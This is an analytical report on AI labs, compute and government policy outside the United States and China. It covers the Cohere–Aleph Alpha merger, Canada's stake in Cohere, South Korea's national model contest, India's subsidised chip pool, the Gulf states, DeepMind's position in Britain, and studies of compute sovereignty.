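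Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced the deal in Berlin on 24 April 2026, with the German and Canadian digital ministers attending. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters that Cohere would buy Aleph Alpha for an undisclosed price. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Cohere's shareholders would receive about 90 per cent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 per cent, and valued the combined company at roughly $20 billion. If both figures are right, Aleph Alpha's shareholders would receive shares worth about $2 billion.

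Most observers regard the merger as a takeover. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* calls it effectively an acquisition by Cohere, and the investor newsletter *Aleph Alpha & Cohere* agrees. The newsletter also suggests that the 90–10 split probably matches the two companies' revenues, but this is doubtful because Cohere's revenue was $240 million, so Aleph Alpha would have needed about $27 million, nearly thirty times its 2023 revenue. Cohere was more likely paying for relationships with German authorities and for the backing of Schwarz Group, which owned over 20 per cent of Aleph Alpha.

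Schwarz Group is both a financier and a supplier in the deal. *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), a joint announcement by the companies and Schwarz Digits, the group's technology arm, promises Cohere €500 million of structured financing and makes Schwarz's cloud service, STACKIT, the technical base for the combined company's European offer. Some of the money may therefore return to Schwarz as payment for computing. The group is building a data centre in Germany with room for 100,000 AI chips, according to CFi.CN. If these were Blackwells, the site would have about 250,000 H100e, far more than Mistral has, but STACKIT's other customers will need some of that capacity.

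Cohere and Aleph Alpha signed their final merger agreement on 16 September 2026, subject to regulators' approval. The combined company will use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and Heidelberg will become a research centre. Ilhan Scheer, one of Aleph Alpha's two chief executives, will be chief operating officer.

Aleph Alpha still makes models, but it gave up competing with the general models behind products such as ChatGPT. dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported in October that the company had released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry.

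### Cohere's new money and what it can buy

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in 2019. Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Cohere sells to companies and governments and has no mass consumer product. Its Command models can run inside a customer's own data centre, and its North service uses them for office work. The 2025 model Command A needs only two chips to run, which helps customers such as banks that want their own copy but have little server space.

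In October 2026 Cohere completed the first part of a funding round that could reach C$7 billion. Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, reports a valuation of C$35.7 billion from Cohere and one of US$20.5 billion from Bloomberg. The two figures are consistent because Bloomberg's excludes the new money. Adding about US$5 billion gives US$25.5 billion, or just under C$36 billion.

After the announcement, Gomez said that Cohere was now the largest AI company outside the United States and China (Trinh, 2026, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*). Cohere's valuation exceeds Mistral's only if it includes the money raised in the new round. Mistral is valued at €21 billion, or about $24 billion, which is more than Cohere was worth before the round.

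The Canadian government is buying up to C$1.6 billion of shares in Cohere, at most about 4.5 per cent of the company at the stated valuation. That stake gives it little say in how Cohere is run, so the conditions of the investment matter more. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere has undertaken to stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada. It has also undertaken to create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in the country by 2030. The government will pay in stages and follow Cohere's progress through regular reports.

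C$1.7 billion is about $1.2 billion. At Leicht's prices for Blackwell-class chips and their data centres, it would buy:

$1.2 billion ÷ $92,000–100,000 ≈ 12,000–13,000 chips ≈ 30,000–33,000 H100e

This is about as much as Mistral's site near Paris and less than 2 per cent of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Chips will be cheaper for a given speed by 2030, so the money may buy several times more computing power, but other labs will benefit too. Trinh reports a larger plan of C$4 billion for research and infrastructure by the end of 2031.

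Cohere's revenue is less certain. Deutscher gives $240 million for 2025, while CFi.CN describes the same sum as annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions. Cohere says its annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165 per cent in the year to September 2026. If it started below $240 million, as seems likely, growth of 165 per cent would bring it to less than about $640 million. By comparison, Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion by the spring.

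Over the same year, the number of customers rose twentyfold to 300. If revenue grew only about 2.7-fold, average revenue per customer fell to roughly an eighth of what it was a year earlier. Cohere may have depended on about 15 large contracts and since added many small ones, or it may have changed how it counts customers. Many of the 300 are probably still trying the product out, so the renewal rate will be a better measure of the business than the customer count.

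### Canada's public compute programme

The stake in Cohere is separate from Canada's programme of public compute, and it gives Canadian researchers no right to use Cohere's chips. The programme dates from December 2024, when the government published its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy with a budget of up to C$2 billion:

| Part | Budget | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Compute Challenge | Up to C$700 million | Companies and consortia that build or expand data centres in Canada |
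| Public infrastructure | Up to C$1 billion | Mainly researchers, with some access for industry and government |
| AI Compute Access Fund | Up to C$300 million | Small and medium-sized companies that buy computing time |

University researchers apply for time on national machines through the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, a publicly funded body. These include clusters linked to the country's three AI institutes, in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Canadian companies with fewer than 500 employees rent computing time from a cloud provider and apply for a partial refund from the Access Fund, which owns no chips. The fund covers up to two-thirds of the bill if the provider is Canadian and half if it is foreign.

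Cohere was the programme's first large beneficiary, receiving up to C$240 million in December 2024 to buy compute at a new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario. CoreWeave was to run the site, so the site's chips count as Canadian by location but American by ownership.

Canada's November 2025 budget set aside a further C$926 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, most of which the government had already planned to spend. If Canada spent the whole C$1 billion for public infrastructure on Blackwell-class chips at Leicht's prices, it would get at most about 19,000 H100e, fewer than Germany's Jupiter has. That would be plenty for university research and for start-ups that adapt existing models. It would also be enough for one large training run at a time if nobody else used the machines.

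### German labs in narrower fields

Black Forest Labs and DeepL avoided competing on general models. Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, makes image generators called FLUX. Its founders had helped create Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used image models. In October 2024, two months after the company's launch, FLUX1.1 ranked first in Artificial Analysis' comparison of image models, which is based on users' votes. An early FLUX model has only 12 billion parameters, so it takes far less compute to train than a leading language model. Investors valued the company at $3.25 billion in December 2025.

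DeepL, in Cologne, has sold machine translation since 2017. In 2023 it installed a cluster of 544 Nvidia H100 chips in 68 machines, and it has since added newer hardware. It had built a business worth $2 billion by 2024 with hardware on this scale. DeepL bases its claim to lead in quality largely on its own blind tests, in which professional linguists preferred its translations to those of Google and ChatGPT.

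Black Forest Labs and DeepL have shown that a lab can reach the top of a narrow field with a few hundred or a few thousand chips, but keeping the lead is harder once the largest labs compete in it. Google and OpenAI overtook Black Forest Labs in image quality during 2025 with models built into their chatbots, and general language models now translate well enough for many purposes. Black Forest Labs and DeepL can still compete on price, speed and integration with other software.

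### Failed contenders or a different business

Critics see Cohere and its peers as labs that tried to reach the frontier and failed. The finance blog OPM Wire points out that Cohere does not appear in rankings of models by usage. It argues that governments do the public a disservice when they favour a vendor with weaker models, and that officials have no special ability to pick the next great company. Aleph Alpha's history supports this view. German politicians and industrialists backed it as a national champion, but within five years of its founding it decided that general models were not worth the money.

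The usage rankings are limited evidence because public figures don't count models that run inside a customer's own data centre, such as a bank's, and these installations are central to what Cohere sells. Revenue is a better measure, and it shows that both Cohere and Mistral are real businesses, though each earns at most a few per cent of what Anthropic does.

Goldman's more favourable interpretation is that these companies and their governments are trying to avoid being left out rather than win the race. The companies sell customers control over their data, local support and the ability to keep working if a foreign supplier cuts them off. Stanciuc describes Mistral's pitch in similar terms, saying that customers once asked who had the most powerful model and now ask how to use one without giving up control.

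Cohere's own statements only partly fit this. Its joint announcement with Aleph Alpha promised faster development of "next-generation frontier models". According to French Tech Journal, Gomez has also argued that a democracy should hold second place in language models, which China now holds. By that standard, Cohere is far behind. If Cohere has chosen another business, it has no need to promise frontier models, unless the promise helps it raise money from governments.

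Competition from open-weight models is a harder problem for the favourable view. A German bank can download Moonshot's Kimi, which is stronger than anything Mistral or Cohere has published, and run it on its own servers, where no data leaves the building and no foreign company can switch it off. Customers can therefore control their data without buying a European or Canadian model. Goldman mentions users' concern that Chinese models favour the Chinese government's positions, and a defence ministry has further reasons to avoid them, but many private companies may care less. Mistral and Cohere can still offer a supplier that answers to local courts, adapts the model to the customer's data and provides support when something breaks. However, a consultancy could do much of that work with another company's model, as Aleph Alpha's software already allows.

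Public money makes it hard to tell how strong demand for Cohere's products is. The Canadian government owns part of Cohere, and the German government is set to become an anchor customer, according to The Next Web. Schwarz Group and Nvidia both invest in Cohere and supply it. Sales to customers without such ties are better evidence of demand, and Cohere has such customers, including the Japanese technology company Fujitsu and the Royal Bank of Canada.

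On balance, the second reading describes Mistral and Cohere better. Neither has come close to the frontier or has the compute to reach it, but both have found customers who will pay for something other than the strongest model. Their valuations assume much more growth, with Cohere's at least 40 times its probable recurring revenue. Aleph Alpha fits the first reading and then the second, since it failed at general models and then became useful enough to German institutions for Cohere to want it.

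Demand for these labs depends heavily on how reliably the United States lets foreign customers use its AI models. In June 2026, the US government briefly blocked foreign access to Anthropic's best models. In *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*, published the same month, Gomez (2026) asked governments to choose between "sovereign AI or digital serfdom". Another cut-off would send more customers to Mistral and Cohere, while several years of reliable access would make it harder for customers to justify paying for a weaker model.

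## AI labs in Israel, India, South Korea, Japan, the Gulf and Britain

Mistral and Cohere raised private money first and won large government backing later. Israel relied instead on its researchers, India on cheap shared chips, South Korea and Japan on industrial groups with state support, and the Gulf states on capital and energy. Britain has a first-tier lab, Google DeepMind, but it belongs to an American company.

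Labs in these countries publish different details about their models, so it helps to put the models on one scale. Training takes roughly six operations for each active parameter and each token of training data:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, is a useful yardstick because it came close to the frontier when it was released.

### Talent without much home compute: Israel

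Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen founded AI21 Labs in 2017, two years before Cohere and Aleph Alpha started. Its first large model, Jurassic-1 (2021), had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3. Jamba 1.5 Large (2024) has 398 billion, with 94 billion active at a time. AI21 raised about $636 million, according to *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים* (אורבך, 2026). Investors valued it at $1.4 billion in 2023.

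Despite its funding, AI21 Labs did not build a lasting business in language models. In April 2026 it was looking for a buyer after failing to break into the market, and its investors hoped to get several billion dollars, according to Globes' *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 Labs* (2026). Talks with Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, ended without a sale. In May AI21 laid off 110 of its 180 employees and stopped selling its language models as separate products. It kept Maestro, a system for managing AI agents that still relies partly on those models.

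Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, called the layoffs "a public acknowledgment of failure". It also reported that many of the engineers were expected to move to Nebius. AI21 denied this, but the two companies did sign a contract worth tens of millions of dollars. Shashua said in July that he would leave, and in November the other two founders were promoting a new product with support from Nvidia. According to Globes, AI21 has changed its focus four times.

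The larger difference between AI21 and Mistral was demand. Mistral could sell independence from American suppliers to European ministries and manufacturers. AI21 had a small home market and mostly had to compete with American labs for foreign customers, who had no particular reason to want an Israeli model. A shortage of chips in Israel probably mattered less, because AI21 could rent compute abroad, as Mistral did until 2025.

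Israeli researchers still attract plenty of money. אורבך reports that Shashua's other AI company, doubleAI, has raised hundreds of millions of dollars at a valuation above $1 billion. In October Nebius agreed to pay $100 million to $130 million for Inferize, a ten-month-old company whose software makes large models faster to launch (Globes' *Nebius acquires 10-month old Israeli startup Inferize* (2026)).

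Much of Israel's AI work takes place in the offices of foreign companies. Nvidia employs thousands of people there, many of them at the former Mellanox, a networking company it bought in 2020. Mellanox's technology links chips in large clusters. Head offices abroad can also close such teams, as Intel did in September 2026 when it shut its Israeli laboratories for AI agents and efficient serving, according to Globes' *Intel shuts down Israel AI lab* (2026).

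Safe Superintelligence is a borderline case because it is an American company with offices in both Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Israel has some of the jobs but little of the ownership. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, more than twenty times AI21's peak valuation, although it had not released a model or product by the end of that year.

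The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency, chose Nebius in 2025 to build a national supercomputer for local researchers and start-ups. Nebius' site has 4,000 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 10,000 H100e, and the public programme gives Israeli users subsidised access to part of it. The whole site has less than a third of the compute of Mistral's site near Paris.

### Public compute lent to local labs: India

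India started with fewer well-funded labs and tried to give many users cheap access to chips. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years. Private data-centre companies offer chips at agreed prices, and the government, instead of buying chips itself, pays up to 40 per cent of the bill for approved start-ups, universities and public bodies.

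By the end of 2025 India's subsidised pool had about 38,000 chips, available at an average price of around ₹65 (75 cents) an hour each. Commercial rates for an H100 were $1.30 to $2 an hour. In February 2026 the government announced another 20,000 chips. If all the chips in the original pool were H100s, they would make up about 0.2 per cent of the world's stock of AI compute at the end of 2025. The real share is uncertain because the pool mixes Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips with Google's TPUs.

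A count of chips also doesn't show who gets to use them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about public computing in general and treats access rules as separate evidence. For India, the best evidence is Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up that the government selected in April 2025 to build a national language model. It received 4,096 H100s for six months, with a subsidy of nearly ₹99 crore (about $11 million).

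Sarvam's first release after the selection was poorly received. Sarvam-M, released in May 2025, was a 24-billion-parameter model adapted from one by the French company Mistral. Deedy Das, an investor at the American firm Menlo Ventures, pointed out that it had only 23 downloads in two days, while a speech model by two South Korean students had about 200,000 in a month. The comparison was harsh, since two days is a short time and many users would have reached the model through Sarvam's own service. Critics had a stronger argument when they objected that Sarvam had adapted a foreign model after being chosen to build an Indian one.

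In February 2026 Sarvam answered that complaint with two models it had trained from scratch, and it published their weights the next month. The larger has 105 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active, and Sarvam trained it on 12 trillion tokens:

6 × 10 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

That is less than a fifth of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. Reviewers received these models much better, especially for how they handled India's 22 official languages, though Sarvam ran many of the published comparisons itself.

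The final run used only a small part of the compute the government had lent. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 4,096 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, more than thirty times what the 105-billion-parameter model needed. Experiments, the smaller model and later stages of training must have used some of the rest, and some chips may have arrived late or stood idle. Sarvam could have trained a much larger model on the same chips if it had had the data, the experience and a reason to do so.

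American companies are building far more compute in India than the mission offers. Google announced $15 billion over five years for a site in Visakhapatnam, Microsoft $17.5 billion by 2029, and Amazon $35 billion by 2030, though Amazon's figure covers all its Indian businesses. Google's investment is twelve times the mission's budget. If the Visakhapatnam site reaches its planned gigawatt and is as efficient as Mistral's site, it will hold about 780,000 H100e, twenty times the original public pool. These projects will raise India's location share quickly, but they don't entitle Sarvam to cheaper chips.

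### Industrial groups with state backing: South Korea

South Korea has large technology companies that can train their own models. In June 2025 the government launched a contest among them to reach 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. Teams that passed each round received chips and other support. The first five teams were led by the cloud unit of the internet company Naver, LG AI Research, the telecoms company SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, part of a games company.

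The contest eliminated some of the strongest candidates. Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated in January 2026. Naver had used a component from Alibaba's Qwen models, which counted against it in a contest for independent models. The government then changed the rules to admit another team, and the start-up Motif Technologies joined. Motif was eliminated in August, while LG, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

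Motif objected because its model had the best score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same scale on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, gives the four scores. The last column compares them with the 58 points of Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model in October:

| Team | Model | Index score | Share of the leader's score |
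|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 47 | 81% |
| Upstage | Solar Open2 | 37 | 64% |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | 60% |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 53% |

The comparison is rough because the Korean scores are two months older. Still, a score of about 55 would have met the 95 per cent target, and none of the four came close. The ministry said Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first among models outside the United States and China, which would put it ahead of any model from Mistral or Cohere.

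Motif lost because of how the government weighted the results. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. Within the benchmark part, the index counted for 25 points, so Motif's lead of 16 index points over LG became a lead of only 4:

16 × 25 ÷ 100 = 4

The gaps between the best and worst teams were 2.4 points in the expert reviews and 5 in the user tests. A team could therefore fall up to 7.4 points behind on those two parts, more than enough to cancel a 4-point lead. The ministry defended the weights by saying it wanted useful products as well as strong models, and that the teams had agreed to the criteria. Seeking useful products is reasonable for a programme to spread AI through industry, but it fits poorly with the original target, which was about performance.

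SK Telecom's A.X K2 is the largest of the models whose size is known, with 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in its predecessor (안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*). It is slightly larger than Mistral Large 3, but it scored 12 points lower than Motif 3.

The state planned to provide about 1,000 B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. These figures are probably per team, since the state plans to give each of the two finalists 1,000 in 2027. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 1,000 B200s can do about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in six months, four times as many as it took to train DeepSeek-R1. The teams had enough compute for the final training run of a strong model, but not for many experiments at that scale.

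Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reports that 215 projects were using 51.8 per cent of the government's 10,104 chips in September 2026, which left about 4,900 idle. That is more than the 3,000 that the three remaining teams would have if each received 1,000. In November the vice minister for science, Ryu Je-myung, said that the 10,000 chips had arrived and were in use (CNA's *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies* (2026)). Both statements could be true if the ministry had assigned all the chips to projects that ran them only part of the time.

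### South Korea's second attempt

In October the government conceded that the contest was too small for its purpose. It plans a separate frontier project, in which it would invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money in return for shares instead of giving grants. Companies must match the investment (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The project would spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data.

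The Rubin chips cost around $34,000 per H100e, slightly below Leicht's $37,000 to $40,000. Each chip costs about $290,000, three times what Leicht allows for a Blackwell and its share of a data centre, but is worth roughly 8 or 9 H100e by Nvidia's published specifications. The 10,000 chips would provide about 85,000 H100e, or a twentieth of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Ryu's stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open-weight models. That is more realistic than matching OpenAI or Anthropic, because all Chinese labs together had only about 240,000 H100e for frontier development at the end of 2024. Money from private partners could double the project's compute. It will be harder to gain the experience that Moonshot and DeepSeek have built over several generations of models.

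The new competition will be open to companies outside the current contest, so Motif and Naver could return (Jie (2026), in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI*). The current contest will continue with a focus on industrial uses, and its two finalists are now due in February 2027. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that both programmes are necessary, since companies and ministries would choose the frontier model if it succeeded. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University says the current contest was itself meant to produce a frontier model, and wants the government to define its new goal first (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). But if the frontier project fails, the current contest's models would be a useful fallback.

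South Korean companies have many more chips on order. In October 2025 Nvidia promised the country 260,000, with 60,000 for Naver Cloud and 50,000 each for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the government. By November 2026 the government had secured the equivalent of about 21,000 B200s, or 52,000 H100e, and expected the rest of its share by early 2027, according to *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit* (Nam, 2026). If all 260,000 chips were Blackwells, they would come to 650,000 H100e, about as much as SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. But the five recipients also want them for factories, cars and robots, so no single lab will have close to that much compute.

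The commitments partly depended on Jensen Huang, who tended to make agreements by handshake. An industry official quoted by Nam suggested reviewing the verbal agreements after Huang's resignation, but Nvidia has already paid 1.34 trillion won ($1 billion) for 4.13 per cent of Naver. The government's Public Growth Fund, which combines state and private money, plans to add more than 10 trillion won for AI-related sectors in 2027 (The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026)).

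### Industrial groups with state backing: Japan

Japan has supported several labs without running one central contest. Its best-known public AI machine, ABCI 3.0, opened in January 2025 with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. At 6,128 H100e, it could complete a training run as large as DeepSeek-R1's in about 19 days if it did nothing else, but researchers and companies share it.

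Preferred Networks, founded in Tokyo in 2014, trains its own models and designs AI chips. Its PLaMo-100B (2024) has 100 billion parameters, and training it took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of R1's total. The Japanese government's GENIAC programme helped pay for the compute. The company has since concentrated on smaller models, including a translation model that Japan's Digital Agency selected for civil servants. SoftBank had more than 10,000 Nvidia chips by mid-2025, and its subsidiary SB Intuitions reported a larger model, with about 460 billion parameters.

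Sakana AI has become more prominent than either without training a large general model. David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded it in Tokyo in 2023. Jones had co-written the transformer paper with Cohere's Aidan Gomez. Sakana is known for merging open-weight models into new ones and for AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. It works with Japanese banks, and investors valued it at about $2.6 billion in November 2025. Strictly speaking, Sakana is outside the three tiers because it mostly builds on other companies' models. This avoids the cost of large training runs, but its best products depend on what other labs publish.

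At the end of 2025 the Japanese government was planning about ¥1 trillion ($6.5 billion) of support over five years for a domestic model of around a trillion parameters. SoftBank and Preferred Networks were among the expected participants in the plan, which resembles South Korea's frontier project.

### Capital and energy: the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Emirates trained large models before they had large data centres. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in September 2023. It trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 A100 chips rented from Amazon:

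6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations

Falcon 180B took almost exactly as much compute to train as DeepSeek-R1 did sixteen months later. Falcon 180B was among the best open-weight models of its day, while R1 came close to the best closed ones. R1 did better because DeepSeek had better methods, which Abu Dhabi could not get by buying chips. Later Falcon models are much smaller, with at most 34 billion parameters.

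Another state institution, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, makes the K2 models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. In September 2025, the university and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 released K2 Think, which they built on Alibaba's Qwen. Three months later, the university released K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. It also published the training data and code, so other researchers can study the whole process.

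G42 is now better known for infrastructure. It is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI and others. The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026 and would power about 157,000 H100e if the site were as efficient as Mistral's. Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, is one of the few companies to have published a figure for working chips. In November 2025 it reported the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates, or about 7,000 H100e.

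Saudi Arabia started later and put most of its effort into one company. Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025, combines data centres, cloud services and models. Its Arabic model ALLaM has 34 billion parameters and runs the app Humain Chat, which opened to the Saudi public in August 2025. Humain's larger plans involve hosting compute for foreign companies, including a 500-megawatt site for xAI and a partnership with Amazon. It appears to be mainly a data-centre business with a small lab.

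For both countries, announcements are far larger than the capacity that other evidence supports:

| Stage | Emirates (H100e) | Saudi Arabia (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| US licences for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Up to 87,500 | Up to 87,500 |
| Recorded clusters, including some that may still be planned | About 500,000 | About 100,000 |
| Large planned sites | 20 million by 2030 | 6.6 million by 2031 |

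Each licence allowed the purchase of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which then had to be installed. The planned sites would therefore need many more licences and years of construction.

Microsoft estimated that 64 per cent of working-age people in the Emirates used generative AI in the second half of 2025, the highest share of any country and more than twice the American share. Most of these users probably used ChatGPT and other foreign products, so the figure shows demand for AI but is weak evidence of demand for Falcon or K2.

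### A first-tier lab under foreign ownership: Britain

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Google merged DeepMind with its Brain team in 2023, and Hassabis still runs the combined lab from London. The lab used about 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, second only to OpenAI. It trains the Gemini models from scratch but does not publish their size. The Gemini app had over 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025.

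Few of DeepMind's chips are likely to be in Britain, since most of Google's large data centres are in the United States. Britain's main public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. DeepMind had about 290 times as much compute. British universities can use Isambard-AI but have no right to use Google's TPUs. In December 2025, however, DeepMind agreed with the government to give British scientists priority access to some of its AI tools.

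Selling DeepMind may have been the only way to keep it at the frontier. No British investor was likely to match what Google spent on it, and the experience of AI21 and Aleph Alpha suggests that an independent DeepMind could have run out of money or customers. But Britain gave up a company that might now be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, along with most of the say in what it builds.

The lab has also trained people who later started companies elsewhere, such as Mistral's Arthur Mensch. David Silver, who led work on its Go-playing program, AlphaGo, left in early 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London, with about $1 billion in investment. No British-owned lab has general models near the frontier. Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion, lost several of that model's creators to Black Forest Labs.

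### The routes compared

Money and chips explain only part of these results. Motif, a start-up, built a stronger model than three much better-known Korean teams, while Abu Dhabi used as much compute on Falcon 180B as DeepSeek did on R1, but its model fell much further short of the frontier. South Korea offers the best example of a way to build labs that others could copy, because it had several competent teams before the state offered them chips. DeepMind is far ahead of all of them, but its success depended on a buyer with Google's resources.

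| Country and route | Chips available | Largest known general model trained from scratch | Measure of use | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel: talent | 10,000 H100e at the Nebius site, partly for public use | Jamba 1.5 Large, 398 billion parameters | AI21 ended separate model sales in May 2026 | Valuable researchers, but its main general lab has retreated |
| India: shared public compute | About 38,000 mixed chips | Sarvam 105B, 105 billion | 23 downloads of Sarvam-M in two days in 2025 | Cheap access and a first large home-trained model |
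| South Korea: industrial groups | 52,000 H100e secured by the government | A.X K2, 688 billion | 51.8% of 10,104 state chips in use | Motif 3, the best model from outside the US and China in August 2026 |
| Japan: industrial groups | 6,128 H100e in ABCI 3.0; over 10,000 chips at SoftBank | SB Intuitions' model, about 460 billion | Civil servants' use of PLaMo for translation | Specialised products, no model near the frontier |
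| Emirates: capital and energy | Up to 500,000 H100e recorded, much of it for foreign companies | Falcon 180B, 180 billion | 64% of working-age people use AI, mostly foreign products | Open research models and a growing data-centre industry |
| Saudi Arabia: capital and energy | About 100,000 H100e recorded | ALLaM, 34 billion | Humain Chat open to the public; number of users unclear | An Arabic model and large hosting plans |
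| Britain: foreign-owned lab | 1.58 million H100e for DeepMind, mostly abroad; 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI | Gemini, size unpublished | Over 750 million monthly users of the Gemini app | A first-tier lab that Google owns |

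## Who controls the chips and models that a country depends on

Labs and chips in one country often belong to or serve companies from another, as with DeepMind in Britain and the new data centres in the Emirates. A country's share of world compute is therefore a poor guide to what would still work if a foreign supplier withdrew. In June 2026, for example, the US government barred foreign users from Anthropic's two best models.

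### Territory, cloud provider and chip maker

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) distinguish three levels of control over compute: the territory where the data centre stands, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the chip maker. They applied these levels to nine cloud providers (three American, three Chinese and three European) that together have about 70 per cent of the world market.

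The researchers counted cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres that a provider offers to customers as one location. They found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The figures for chip makers come from Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a summary of the same research.

| Level | What a country needs | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
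| Territory | A cloud region with AI chips on its soil | 33 countries, 24 of them with chips suited to training |
| Provider | Such a region, run by a domestically owned cloud company | The United States, China and a handful of European countries |
| Chip maker | A domestic supplier of the chips | The United States and China |

American companies supply over 95 per cent of the chips, according to Voronoi. This fits estimates that Chinese-designed chips made up about 4 per cent of the world's stock of compute at the end of 2025. The provider count is probably too strict, because it covers only nine large companies and misses smaller local ones.

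Hawkins and colleagues think the most relevant level depends on what a government wants. Attracting data centres can make a country's supply of compute more secure, but the country also has to provide electricity, water and land.

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier census by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, covered only the American and Chinese providers and sorted countries by the best Nvidia chip on offer there in October 2023. The United States and China stood apart from all other countries.

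| Group | Members | Best chip available | What the government could regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | 15, including Britain, France, Japan and India | A100 (2020) or H100 | Training, for example by requiring an audit first |
| Compute South | 13, including Brazil, Malaysia and Switzerland | V100 (2017) | Which AI systems run on local chips |
| Compute Desert | All other countries | None | Very little through compute |

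Counting cloud regions shows where customers can find AI chips, but not how many chips there are. China had 27 regions with AI chips and the United States had 22, although the United States had far more compute. The census also leaves out government machines and Google's TPUs. It classed Finland as part of the Compute Desert even though the country's LUMI supercomputer has 11,912 AMD chips. It put the United Arab Emirates, which now has some of the world's largest planned sites, in the same category.

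The provider's nationality matters because governments claim authority over their own companies abroad. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American investigators can obtain a warrant for data that an American company holds in any country. China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach.

### Who runs data centres outside the United States

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this kind of foreign authority could apply. They searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, checked each source by hand, and stopped in the third quarter of 2024. They found 775 existing or planned data centres, supercomputers and clouds in 123 countries, with $360 billion of investment.

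The operator here means the company that runs the data centre or provides its cloud service. A project is classified by its operator's nationality because the operator's home government may have legal power over the project. The nationality of lenders and chip suppliers does not count, so a German-run data centre full of Nvidia chips would count as German.

| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
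|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for almost half of the total value. If every unidentified operator were American, the American share of the value would be 84 per cent. Excluding projects with unidentified operators, it is 75 per cent, which is probably too high because the researchers began with a list of well-known companies and were more likely to miss small local operators.

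Investment is also a rough measure of compute. The sample includes ordinary data centres and projects not yet built, and it predates the largest Gulf announcements. Richardson and colleagues call their result an initial estimate and think the Chinese figures are too low, because little information about Chinese projects is public.

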